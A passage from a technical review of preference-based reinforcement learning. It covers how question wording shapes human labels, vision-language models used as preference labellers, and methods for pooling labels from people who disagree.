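Most groups in these experiments had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated each label as independent, although labels from the same person are not. The trained groups also saw a different question from the control group when they labelled, so the measured effect of training includes some effect of the question's wording. All the experiments used small maps with rewards that people could count, and the researchers recommend trying the interventions on robots next.

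### Better labels or narrower ones

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change only how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. This is reasonable because no formula will describe every labeller, so some agreement about what the question means is bound to help. The contractors in 2017 had such an agreement because they were instructed to judge only what happened in the clip. Asking "which is better?" without explanation leaves each person to guess what the researcher wants, so the answers are no purer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their answers because they believed the answers would train an AI system, and they compare collecting preferences to designing a survey.

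But training labellers to judge by one criterion also prevents them from reporting what that criterion leaves out. A labeller trained on partial return can no longer report that an agent was heading the wrong way, because the loss comes after the clip ends. A labeller trained on regret cannot report that a gamble paid off. If a volunteer in Cao and colleagues' study had learned to follow the returns on the screen, the data would have looked cleaner, but the label would no longer have recorded that the movement looked clumsy.

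The experiments could not detect this kind of loss because participants were told the reward they were supposed to express, so closer agreement with the formula was almost by definition an improvement. In a real application, there is no table of coins and penalties to give labellers. People trained to calculate may judge by whatever is easiest to count, such as distance covered, and ignore qualities like smoothness that led the designers to ask for preferences.

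Regret looks like the safer of the two targets. It is closer to what people do without training, and labels that follow it contain more of the information an agent needs. Partial return is easier to teach and much easier to compute with, but the training experiment shows that labels can fit a model better even when the model learns less from them. Greater agreement with the formula is therefore not enough to show that a training programme works. A better check would be to train one agent on labels from trained people and another on labels from untrained people, then ask a separate group, who have learned neither formula, which agent behaves better.

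Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate datasets with separate questions, so that less information is lost. People can then say that winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing, and also that buying the ticket was a bad decision. A method that took into account which question each label answered could learn from both.

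## Vision-language models as labellers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording the question changed people's labels only slightly. Wording matters more when the labeller is a vision-language model, because the prompt is its only information about what the user wants. But the model can answer thousands of queries without fatigue.

### How RL-VLM-F gets a label

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, kept PEBBLE's training loop and replaced the person or scripted teacher with a vision-language model. Each label takes four steps:

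1. The program picks two images at random from those recorded during training.
2. It sends both to the model with a short goal, such as "to open the drawer". It asks what each image shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal.
3. It sends the model's written answer back without the images and asks for a verdict: 0 for the first image, 1 for the second, or −1 if the text is unsure or finds no difference.
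4. It discards pairs marked −1 and fits the reward model to the rest with the usual cross-entropy loss.

Only the goal in the prompt changes from task to task. Asking for the preference directly, without the written comparison, lowered success on three of four tasks. Asking for a score from 0 to 1 instead of a preference did worse on all seven tasks in the study. On the drawer task, most of the scores were probably 0, so the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere.

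Google's Gemini-Pro labelled six of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-4V labelled cloth folding, where Gemini did poorly. On every task except cloth folding, agents trained on these labels did at least as well as agents trained on labels computed from the benchmark reward. They did better on Sweep Into, where a robot arm pushes a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect the benchmark reward explains the difference, since it also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

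### What changes when a model replaces a person

The labels take little human effort, but they are not always fast to collect. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, needed about 10 hours to get 10,000 comparisons from Gemini, or 3.6 seconds each, which is about as long as the 2017 contractors took. In Wu, Liu and colleagues' *SPEAR* (2026), an open model with 78 billion parameters took about 30 seconds per query. However, a program can send many queries at once and run overnight.

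RL-VLM-F also compares single images instead of clips. A single image can show how far a drawer is open, but not how fast it is moving or how hard the arm is pulling. Luu and colleagues showed Gemini only the first, middle and last frames of each clip, because sending 30 frames made queries much slower.

The prompt fixes the goal, so the standard does not drift over time. The method needs no human labels, but someone still has to write the goal, and some of the prompts come close to being reward functions. For Sweep Into, the model's instruction was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". For the arm tasks, Wang and colleagues also made the questions easier by moving the camera, starting the gripper near the object and making the robot transparent in the images.

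### How accurate the labels are

Wang and colleagues checked the answers against the benchmark reward. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones on every task, and accuracy generally rose as the two images differed more in progress towards the goal.

Luu and colleagues measured both the accuracy of Gemini's labels and their effect on the policy. They trained policies directly on the labels with Contrastive Preference Learning:

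| Task | Labels matching the benchmark | "Equal" answers | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 70% | 3% | 85% | 87% |
| Sweep Into | 69% | 11% | 66% | 84% |
| Plate Slide | 81% | 36% | 59% | 57% |
| Door Open | 70% | 10% | 71% | 85% |

On three tasks about 30% of the labels were wrong, but scores fell by anywhere from 2 to more than 18 percentage points compared with correct labels, so the error rate alone did not predict the loss well. The labels also account for only part of these scores, since a policy that copied the recordings succeeded 52% of the time on average.

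Dropping the "equal" answers improved success slightly on all four tasks. In B-Pref, by contrast, ties sometimes made a scripted teacher more useful than an oracle. This may be because a scripted teacher reports a tie only when the returns are close, while a model may answer "equal" because it cannot detect a difference.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. One task was CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The other was Meta-World's Soccer, in which a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on labels with the same share of errors placed at random:

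| Task | Parameters | Error rate | Return with the model's labels | Return with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 46% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 1% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 30% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model's CartPole labels were barely more accurate than chance, yet the agent learned to balance the pole fairly well. When the labels had random errors at the same rate, the agent failed completely. The paper's explanation is that the model mostly confused images that looked alike, so it still ranked an upright pole above a falling one.

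Suppose that 80% of the pairs look nearly identical and the model guesses on them, while on the other 20% it is right 71% of the time. Its overall error rate is then 46%. If errors at that rate were spread randomly over all pairs, only 54% of the labels on the clear pairs would be right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 71% implies a gap in reward of about 0.9, and 54% a gap of less than 0.2. The clear pairs therefore give the reward model a signal about five times as strong as they would if the errors were random.

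The other rows are much weaker evidence, because the larger models had only one run each. On CartPole, random errors did better than the larger models' own errors. The single runs also cannot show whether the 32-billion-parameter model was really a better Soccer labeller than the 72-billion one.

No agent trained on labels from the Qwen2.5-VL models learned to solve Soccer. The ball was sometimes almost hidden behind the goal, and the task requires judging depth. But Wu and colleagues reached 95% success on Soccer with labels from InternVL3-78B, another open model, and RL-VLM-F reached 75% with the same labeller. The failure therefore came from the particular models, prompts and camera views rather than the task itself.

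### Asking about each pair in both orders

A labeller comparing two images should give the same answer whichever comes first. Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested this in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They took 100 images per task and paired each with itself and with every other image in both orders, which made 10,000 queries per task. Ovis2, an open model with 16 billion parameters, labelled the Meta-World tasks, and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, labelled tasks in a cluttered simulated kitchen.

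| Task | Labeller | Chose the second image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | Ovis2 | 81% | 59% |
| Window Open | Ovis2 | 94% | 55% |
| Drawer Open | Ovis2 | 93% | 48% |
| Door Open | Ovis2 | 89% | 49% |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL | 40% | 75% |
| Top burner | Qwen3-VL | 41% | 70% |
| Light switch | Qwen3-VL | 56% | 60% |

On two tasks, Ovis2 did no better than always choosing the second image, which would score 49.5%. Qwen3-VL had no strong preference for either position.

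Even heavily biased answers can contain information. On Window Open, Ovis2 chose the first image only 639 times. A verdict is consistent if the model prefers the same image in both orders, which requires one "first" answer, so at most 639 of the 4,950 pairs of different images can have had a consistent verdict. The reported accuracy implies that at least 90% of those verdicts were right. Keeping only consistent verdicts would have produced a small but accurate dataset, though it would have required two queries per pair and discarded at least 87% of the pairs. It would not have helped on Drawer Open, where accuracy was below chance.

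The bias does less harm when the program puts the images in random order. The bias is then equally likely to favour either image, so the wrong labels mostly cancel and shrink the learned reward differences towards zero. If a program always put the newer image second, the same bias would train the reward model to score the agent's most recent behaviour higher.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

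Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to limit what a wrong label can do. Their method, VLM-PBRS, gives the agent a true reward of 1 for each step on which the object is in its goal position, and 0 otherwise. It uses the labels only for potential-based reward shaping, which adds a bonus for moving to a more promising state. The potential $\Phi(s)$ is an estimate of how promising a state is, and the bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

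$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. VLM-PBRS gets the potential from a model fitted to the labels, squeezed into the range from 0 to 0.9. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The method sets the potential of the final state to zero, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. That amount depends only on where the agent started, so the bonuses cannot change which policy is best.

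If the labels wrongly favoured holding the gripper above a drawer, RL-VLM-F would reward the agent on every step it stayed there. With potential-based shaping, ignoring the discount, moving from a potential of 0.3 to one of 0.7 adds 0.4 to the total reward once, and moving back subtracts 0.4. Even with shaping, the mistake can waste training time by sending the agent to the wrong place.

VLM-PBRS learned faster than an agent with only the true reward on every task tested, though only slightly faster on the two where Ovis2's labels were no better than chance. Adding RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly to the true reward interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks. In a separate Door Open test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave labels of a fixed accuracy. The agent eventually learned the task even when every label was wrong, and labels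 clearly helped once their accuracy reached 60%.

This protection requires a program that can recognise success. It suits tasks like opening a drawer, where the drawer is either open or not, but not doing a backflip or feeding someone comfortably.

### Asking only questions the model can answer

Wu and colleagues found that RL-VLM-F's prompt often made models favour the later candidate and mix up details between images. SPEAR therefore has the model describe each candidate separately before comparing them, and encourages it to abstain when the evidence is weak. To test this, they took pairs of frames from demonstrations of four tasks and averaged the answers of five open models:

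| Frames between the two images | Abstentions | Accuracy when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 76% | 62% |
| 6–10 | 71% | 85% |
| 11–20 | 67% | 97% |
| 21–30 | 48% | 99% |
| 31 or more | 28% | 99.7% |

These figures probably overstate how well the models label. In a successful demonstration, a later frame usually shows more progress, whereas an untrained agent produces many pairs of images that differ but in which neither is closer to the goal.

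A query takes time even when the vision-language model abstains, so SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the model will answer. SPEAR scores each pair by multiplying the predicted probability of an answer by the expected information from that answer. A pair with expected information of 0.6 and a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.12, and one with 0.3 and an 80% chance scores 0.24, so SPEAR queries the second. CLARIFY follows a similar principle with human labellers.

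On Drawer Open, SPEAR without its other main addition reached 30% success after 960 queries, while RL-VLM-F needed 1,640. At that success rate, they had received almost the same number of usable answers, 676 and 729 respectively. Nearly all of the reduction in queries came from avoiding abstentions, and total time fell from 13.6 hours to 9.1.

The other addition is a rough reward that the vision-language model writes as code, which guides the agent until it stops making progress. Without it, the early images may show only aimless movement. Across six Meta-World tasks, SPEAR averaged 89% success, compared with 65% for RL-VLM-F and 51% for PEBBLE with a scripted teacher. PEBBLE had no starting reward, so its comparison with SPEAR is not a fair test of the labellers.

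Wu and colleagues used a simulated labeller to test the parts of SPEAR separately on Drawer Open. Choosing queries by expected information alone gave a 21% success rate, choosing them by how likely the labeller was to answer gave 70%, and combining the two gave 81%. The simulated labeller erred and abstained mostly on pairs with similar returns, so this test assumes the pattern of errors that SPEAR handles best.

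SPEAR also learned three tasks directly on a physical robot, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the labeller. Opening a drawer took 720 comparisons and 18,200 steps of about one second each, or roughly five hours of movement. A person put the object back after every 50 steps.

### Ratings and rankings

Another way to handle pairs that a model cannot tell apart is to ask for ratings instead of comparisons. ERL-VLM, which Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, has Gemini rate one image or clip at a time, for example as bad, average or good, so every answer is usable.

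Early in training, almost all behaviour is rated "bad", so a reward model can fit the ratings by predicting "bad" for everything. Comparisons largely avoid this problem. ERL-VLM addresses it by putting examples of every rating in each training batch and giving rare ratings more weight. It also replaces cross-entropy with mean absolute error, which tolerates noise better and brought the largest improvement. The same loss made no difference for Müller and Kudenko, possibly because Ovis2's errors came mainly from its bias towards the second image.

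ERL-VLM did best on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks, with three runs each. Its advantage over RL-VLM-F was largest on 20 simulated household tasks that shared 1,500 queries. On those tasks, RL-VLM-F had only 75 comparisons per task and learned almost nothing.

This may be consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that scores are worse than comparisons, because choosing among three described grades is much easier than giving a score between 0 and 1, and ERL-VLM also corrects for imbalance. Four grades did worse than two or three on both tasks tested. Two worked best for Sweep Into, where the object is either in the hole or not, and three worked best for Drawer Open. For the household tasks, the prompt added a form of reward shaping by defining "average" to include moments when the target object came into view.

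*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026) goes the other way and has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images in one call. The reward model learns from the Plackett-Luce formula, which treats a ranking as repeatedly choosing the best of what is left. For three images,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}+e^{\hat R(C)}} \times \frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(B)}+e^{\hat R(C)}}$$

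With predicted rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the two choices have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.73, so the ranking has a probability of 0.49. For two images, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. A simpler alternative splits each ranking into pairs. These are the success rates for rankings of four images and for pairs, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Model calls per run | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
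|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rankings | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 728 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Single pairs | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Oracle baseline | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Results varied widely between runs, and whole and split rankings did not differ significantly at any size after correcting for the number of tests. On two tasks, the large gap to the oracle suggests that the format of the question was not the main obstacle. Asking for one ranking of three images per round cut the calls to 182, but success on Drawer Open ranged from 0% to 85% between runs.

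### Pooling several language models

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses several language models to try to make up for the mistakes of any one. Each model is given a description of the task and of the robot's state and actions, but no images, and writes a program that scores a whole clip. In effect, each program is a scripted teacher whose reward was written by a language model. Once written, the programs can label any number of clips with little extra compute.

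To combine the scores for clips A and B, PrefCLM first scales each program's two scores so that they add up to 1. It then converts them into degrees of belief in A, B and "undecided", with more for "undecided" when the scores are close. Dempster's rule, a method for combining uncertain evidence, merges these beliefs across programs. Suppose two programs favour A by 0.52 to 0.48 and a third favours B by 0.9 to 0.1. A majority vote picks A, but PrefCLM gives B about 84% of the combined belief. This is better than the majority vote if the third program detects a fall that the others miss, but worse if it is badly written and exaggerates the difference between the clips.

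With ten copies of GPT-4o, PrefCLM came close to scripted teachers on most of six simulated tasks and beat them on two arm tasks. It also outperformed majority voting. Results improved as the number of copies rose from one to three to ten, but using twenty added almost nothing. Copies of one model probably share many errors, which no way of combining their outputs can remove. An optional check discards programs whose labels differ too often from an expert's on 15 pairs.

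PrefCLM can also revise its programs after a user comments on the robot's behaviour. Ten people tested this with a robot arm that brings a spoon to the mouth; one sample comment was a request for a more curved path. They rated the resulting policy more satisfying than both the original and one adapted with a single language model. Their ratings are better evidence of what users want than agreement with a benchmark, although the group was small.

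### What must be visible and what the prompt must say

Wang and colleagues' main explicit assumption is that one or more images show how well the agent is doing. The listwise study required trying several cameras to find tasks that worked, and its models did poorly on grasping. Some requirements are hard to see from any angle. The labels did not train SPEAR's physical robot arm to be gentle, and it could push too hard on a handle, so Wu and colleagues restricted its workspace and added a penalty for blocked movements.

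The prompt must also specify what the user wants. Müller and Kudenko had to specify which burner they meant and that the light switch was on a panel above the stove. They also describe a harder choice between two robot arms, one that has moved an object closer to its goal but dropped it, and one that has made less progress but still holds the object. A short description of the goal does not determine which is better, so the model's label depends on priorities the user may not share.

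Finally, the model's errors must not all be biased in the same direction. Confusing similar images often does little harm, and a bias toward the second image largely cancels out if the order is random. But a ball hidden behind the goal can cause a systematic error, like the misleading camera angle in OpenAI's grasping task, and swapping the images or adding more models would probably not correct it.

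## Labels pooled from people who disagree

Pooling labels from several language models helps when their errors differ. Pooling labels from people raises a further problem, because people may want different things. Suppose 60% of labellers firmly prefer clip A to clip B, and the other 40% firmly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model fits this split by making A's predicted return higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. This gap represents a mild preference for A, although every labeller has a firm preference for one clip or the other.

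Labellers who all want the same thing can also produce a 60% share for A:

| Why the labels conflict | How 100 labellers produce the 60% | Same answer if asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Different aims | 60 always pick A and 40 always pick B | 100% |
| Different skill | A is clearly better, but only 20 can tell and 80 guess | 60% |
| Inconsistency | Everyone mildly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time | 52% |

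If the labellers are inconsistent, a reward gap of 0.41 is right. If they differ in skill, the gap should be much wider, and if they differ in aims, no single reward is right. One label per person isn't enough to tell which case applies. Most projects ignore the question. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) cite three language-model projects that treated all their labels as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

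### Pooled labels and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. It covers who the labeller was, which instructions they had and any lapse of judgement. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such labels ranks the options by a voting rule, the Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

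$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, and an option's comparison with itself counts as one half. The proof works because the gradient with respect to each option's score is zero at the best fit. This means that an option's total predicted wins over all its opponents equal its total wins in the labels, so an option that wins more often must get a higher score.

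The Borda count can depart from average utility, as an example from the paper shows. Think of the options as three ways of walking, which three groups of labellers value differently:

| Share of labellers | Walk A | Walk B | Walk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Walk A has the highest average, and 60% of labellers prefer it to each of the others. But 90% prefer B to C, which gives B the highest Borda count. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels scores B about 0.15 above A, so it gives A a 46% chance of beating B, although 60% of the labels on that pair favour A.

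B leads only because C is among the options, and A would win without it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the ranking of two good walks could therefore depend on which bad walks the agent recorded. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a separate score for each option and pairs drawn at random. Disagreement sampling does not draw pairs at random, so the exact rule will differ for methods that use it.

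The Borda count also rewards dishonest answers. The largest group wants A to win, and its members can help by claiming to prefer C to B. If slightly more than a sixth of them do this, B's count falls below A's.

When labels are pooled, strong preferences get little extra weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This benefits the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need the grant. Maximising average utility would avoid this, but it would also give a small group with extreme views great influence, and the researchers consider that potentially dangerous.

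Pooling is less harmful when the hidden differences amount to random noise. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, the fit ranks options by average utility under mild conditions. Otherwise, the comparisons may not be enough to recover the average. Suppose option A is worth 0 to everyone, and B is worth 3 to half the labellers and −1 to the rest. B's average is 1. If B were instead worth 1 to the first half and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1, but every labeller would give the same answers. Knowing who gave each label would not help here, because the labels don't record how strongly each person prefers one option to the other.

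### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each option instead of a single one. One version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and computes

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1, the probability is 92% when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 64% when both are 2. A second version spreads probability over ten fixed score levels.

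The model can learn the spread from ordinary comparisons. For example, walk A might win 60% of its comparisons with each of B and C, even though B nearly always beats C. No single score for A can reproduce that pattern, but a wide spread of scores can.

The main test used chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the more helpful response in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. The prompts revealed which aim applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data with the opposite aim. When GPT-3.5 used the same aim as the original labeller, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time.

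They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one, using 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The cautious versions score a response by the bottom 1% of its predicted range:

| Reward model trained on both aims | Preferred the harmful response | Identified the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
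| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The researchers reduced the failures only when they used the spread cautiously. The spread also showed that the data mixed two aims, helpfulness and harmlessness. In the mean-and-standard-deviation version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the combined data.

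A wide spread can come from disagreement or from responses that are hard to judge, and the model does not distinguish the two. Caution is also a poor general rule. It works for jailbreaks because disagreement there is a sign of danger. But advice about the Pell Grant would have a wide spread because some students badly need it, and a cautious model would probably rank it even lower.

### PrefMoE: several reward experts

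PrefMoE, which Yuan and colleagues released in May 2026, combines four reward models, called experts. A shared transformer first processes the states and actions in a clip. A small network, the router, then gives each expert a weight $g_k$ based on the whole clip, and the reward at each step is the weighted average

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k\, \hat r_t^{\,k}$$

The weights add to one, and all the experts contribute to every clip. Training uses the cross-entropy loss plus a balancing term, $\sum_k (\bar g_k - \tfrac{1}{4})^2$, where $\bar g_k$ is expert $k$'s average weight over a batch. This term is zero when the experts get equal weight on average and 0.75 when one expert gets everything. Without it, one expert took over within 1,000 passes through the data.

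With only one expert, PrefMoE is the same as PrefMMT, the earlier transformer with separate attention for states and actions. These are the average scores with human labels:

| Tasks | Labellers | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six walking and running datasets | 100 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Two ant mazes | 100 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Five arm tasks | 10 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

PrefMMT did better on two of the arm tasks. Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of labellers on the walking and running tasks while keeping the number of labels fixed. The two methods were about equal with 10 labellers, but with 100, PrefMMT was clearly worse than it had been with 10, while PrefMoE had hardly changed. This is the best evidence that PrefMoE's extra experts help with disagreement between labellers.

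It is less clear how the experts help, because the router's input is the clip and doesn't identify the labeller. If 60 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, PrefMoE makes the same prediction for all 100, and the best gap is still 0.41. The model can only use different standards for different kinds of clip. Yuan and colleagues suggest that on Hopper, one expert gave more weight to a stable gait and another to forward progress.

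PrefMoE was also more robust to random errors. It lost about 3.4 points for each extra 10% of labels flipped, half as much as PrefMMT. Random flips do not reflect any group's taste, so some of this robustness may come simply from averaging four experts. A version with equal, fixed expert weights would test this, but the study did not include one.

### PREC: a small set of representative rewards

Kim and colleagues created the 30 simulated users described earlier to test PREC, a method from July 2026 that sorts users into groups and learns one reward for each group. They chose not to train a separate policy for each user for practical reasons. For example, makers of medical exoskeletons in the United States must validate their software and evaluate it clinically, which would be hard to do for every user's policy.

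PREC works from labels that call a single clip good or bad, and it needs to know who gave each one:

1. A network learns to predict how an action will change the state, using everyone's clips but no labels. The reward models take its internal representation as their input.
2. The method assigns each user to the reward model that best explains all of that user's labels.
3. It retrains each reward model on its own group's labels. Labels from other users count for 5% as much, which keeps a small group's model from overfitting.
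4. After eight rounds of steps 2 and 3, it trains one policy per group.

Many labels per person make the assignment reliable. Suppose one reward model gives each of a user's labels a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.6. The odds favour the first model by only 1.17 to 1 after one label, but by about 2,200 to 1 after 50.

The simulated users judge Hopper and Walker on the three qualities named earlier. For Ant and Cheetah, the qualities are stable posture, steady direction and closeness to a target speed. Kim and colleagues adapted B-Pref's five flaws, each equally likely, from pairs to single clips, whose scores run from 0 to 1 and count as good above 0.5:

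| Flaw | What happens to the label | 16% noise | 28% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Drawn at random, with "good" likelier for high scores | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| Myopic | Recomputed with less weight on early steps | Factor of 0.90 per step | Factor of 0.85 per step |
| Mistake | Reversed with a fixed probability | 10% | 20% |
| Skip | Dropped with a fixed probability | 10% | 25% |
| Equal | Set halfway between good and bad if the score is near 0.5 | Within 0.10 | Within 0.20 |

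The percentages are shares of labels altered, not error rates. Skipped and halfway labels must count towards the 28%, since reversals alone could hardly add up to that much. The stochastic flaw is also more severe than it looks, because with β at 1, even a clip with a perfect score of 1 gets the label "good" only 62% of the time. About a fifth of all labels are therefore close to random. Every user has the same mix of flaws, so the users differ in aims but not in skill.

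With 50 labels per user, PREC grouped people with similar weights better than methods that first analysed each user separately. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separated groups, PREC scored 0.64 for two groups, and the best competing method scored 0.62. For five groups, the scores were 0.54 and 0.27.

Kim and colleagues then scored each policy with the formulas of the users it served. They compared the methods by the average score, the average among the worst-off 30% and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. With 50 or 100 correct labels per user, PREC with three or five groups beat both a single pooled reward and a separate reward for each user on all three measures. The pattern largely held with noisy labels.

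Grouping people matters less when each person gives many labels. On Hopper, learning a separate reward for each user gave the highest average and geometric mean scores once each user had given 500 labels. The pooled reward scored well for the worst-off users when labels were few, but its score for them fell sharply between 100 and 500 labels per user.

The simulated users all call a clip good above the same score, but real users would also differ in strictness. PREC might put someone who is satisfied with most clips and someone who is satisfied with almost none in different groups, even if they would rank the clips identically.

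### Modelling skill and choosing whom to ask

Other methods assume that labellers share one reward and differ only in how reliably they recognise it. A separate rationality coefficient β represents each labeller's reliability, and the method selects which labeller to query.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less reliable labeller is sometimes the better choice, because mistakes can reveal how much better one option is than another. Suppose A is already known to be better than B, but not whether the gap is 2 or 3. A labeller with a β of 1 picks B 12% of the time if the gap is 2 and 5% if it is 3, so a few dozen answers help to distinguish the two. A labeller with a β of 4 would almost never pick B in either case.

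One method, tested on a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 labellers whose reliability β ranged from 0 to 4, queried whichever labeller was expected to reduce its error the most. It queried reliable labellers first, to learn which restaurants were better, and less reliable ones later, to learn by how much. This worked better than always querying the most reliable labeller. The advantage depends on labellers' errors following the Bradley-Terry formula, because a labeller who errs equally often on every pair reveals nothing about how much better one restaurant is than another.

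A teacher's skill can also depend on the question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, trained PEBBLE with four scripted teachers, each reliable only on certain kinds of behaviour. Sending each query to the teacher most reliable on it, instead of to one chosen at random, raised the average return from 259 to 890 on Walker and from 396 to 756 on CartPole, though the CartPole results varied widely between runs. These gains are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because the program was given every teacher's skill on every query, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say would not be feasible with real people.

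Freedman and colleagues estimate skill by giving every labeller the same pair many times. If a labeller picks the worse option with probability $w$, then

$$\beta \times \text{gap} = \log\frac{1-w}{w}$$

A labeller who picks the worse option 27% of the time scores 1.0 (the log-odds of picking the better option), and one who picks the worse option 5% of the time scores 2.9. The reward gap between the options is the same for both labellers, so the second has about three times the β of the first. This calculation assumes that all labellers share the same reward. Someone who prefers the "worse" option would get a negative score, as if they were choosing wrongly on purpose.

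At each step, their method also chooses whether to act on what it has learned or pay for an answer, planning several steps ahead. In one test, it recommended conferences to a student using advice from three simulated professors, one of whom answered at random. It learned the values of different kinds of paper much more accurately when it could choose the professor than when the professor was picked at random. With random picks, it usually failed to find the best conference. In a second test, the "teachers" were a symptom survey and two kinds of COVID-19 test. Both problems involved only three kinds of item, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that neural-network rewards would require approximations.

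### Telling disagreement from error

The methods need different information and interpret a dissenting label differently:

| Method | What it must know about labellers | How it treats consistent dissent | People in its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | Nothing | As a wider spread, like error | Crowd workers, with half the labels replaced by GPT-3.5's |
| PrefMoE | Nothing | Averages it, unless it depends on the kind of clip | 10 or 100 crowd workers |
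| PREC | Who gave each label, with many labels per person | As a sign of another group | None |
| Teacher selection | Who gave each label, and each person's skill or answers to a shared pair | As low skill | None |

Only PrefMoE was tested on real disagreement within a group of people. Yuan and colleagues scored its policies on the benchmark and found that the agents performed the tasks better, but they did not show that any of the labellers would have been happier with the agents.

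Knowing who gave each label is not enough to interpret it. Suppose one person always prefers the smoother walk while everyone else prefers the faster one. PREC could give that person a separate reward. Hosseini and colleagues' method could instead learn a negative trust value for that person and treat their labels as evidence for the faster walk. Freedman and colleagues warn that skill scores may also track seniority, education or cultural background, so a method that relies on these scores could stop asking some groups for labels.

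One way to tell labelling mistakes from real disagreement is to include some pairs whose answer nobody disputes, such as a robot walking and one lying on its back. A labeller who gets these wrong is probably careless or confused, while one who gets them right but consistently gives unusual answers on other pairs probably wants something different.
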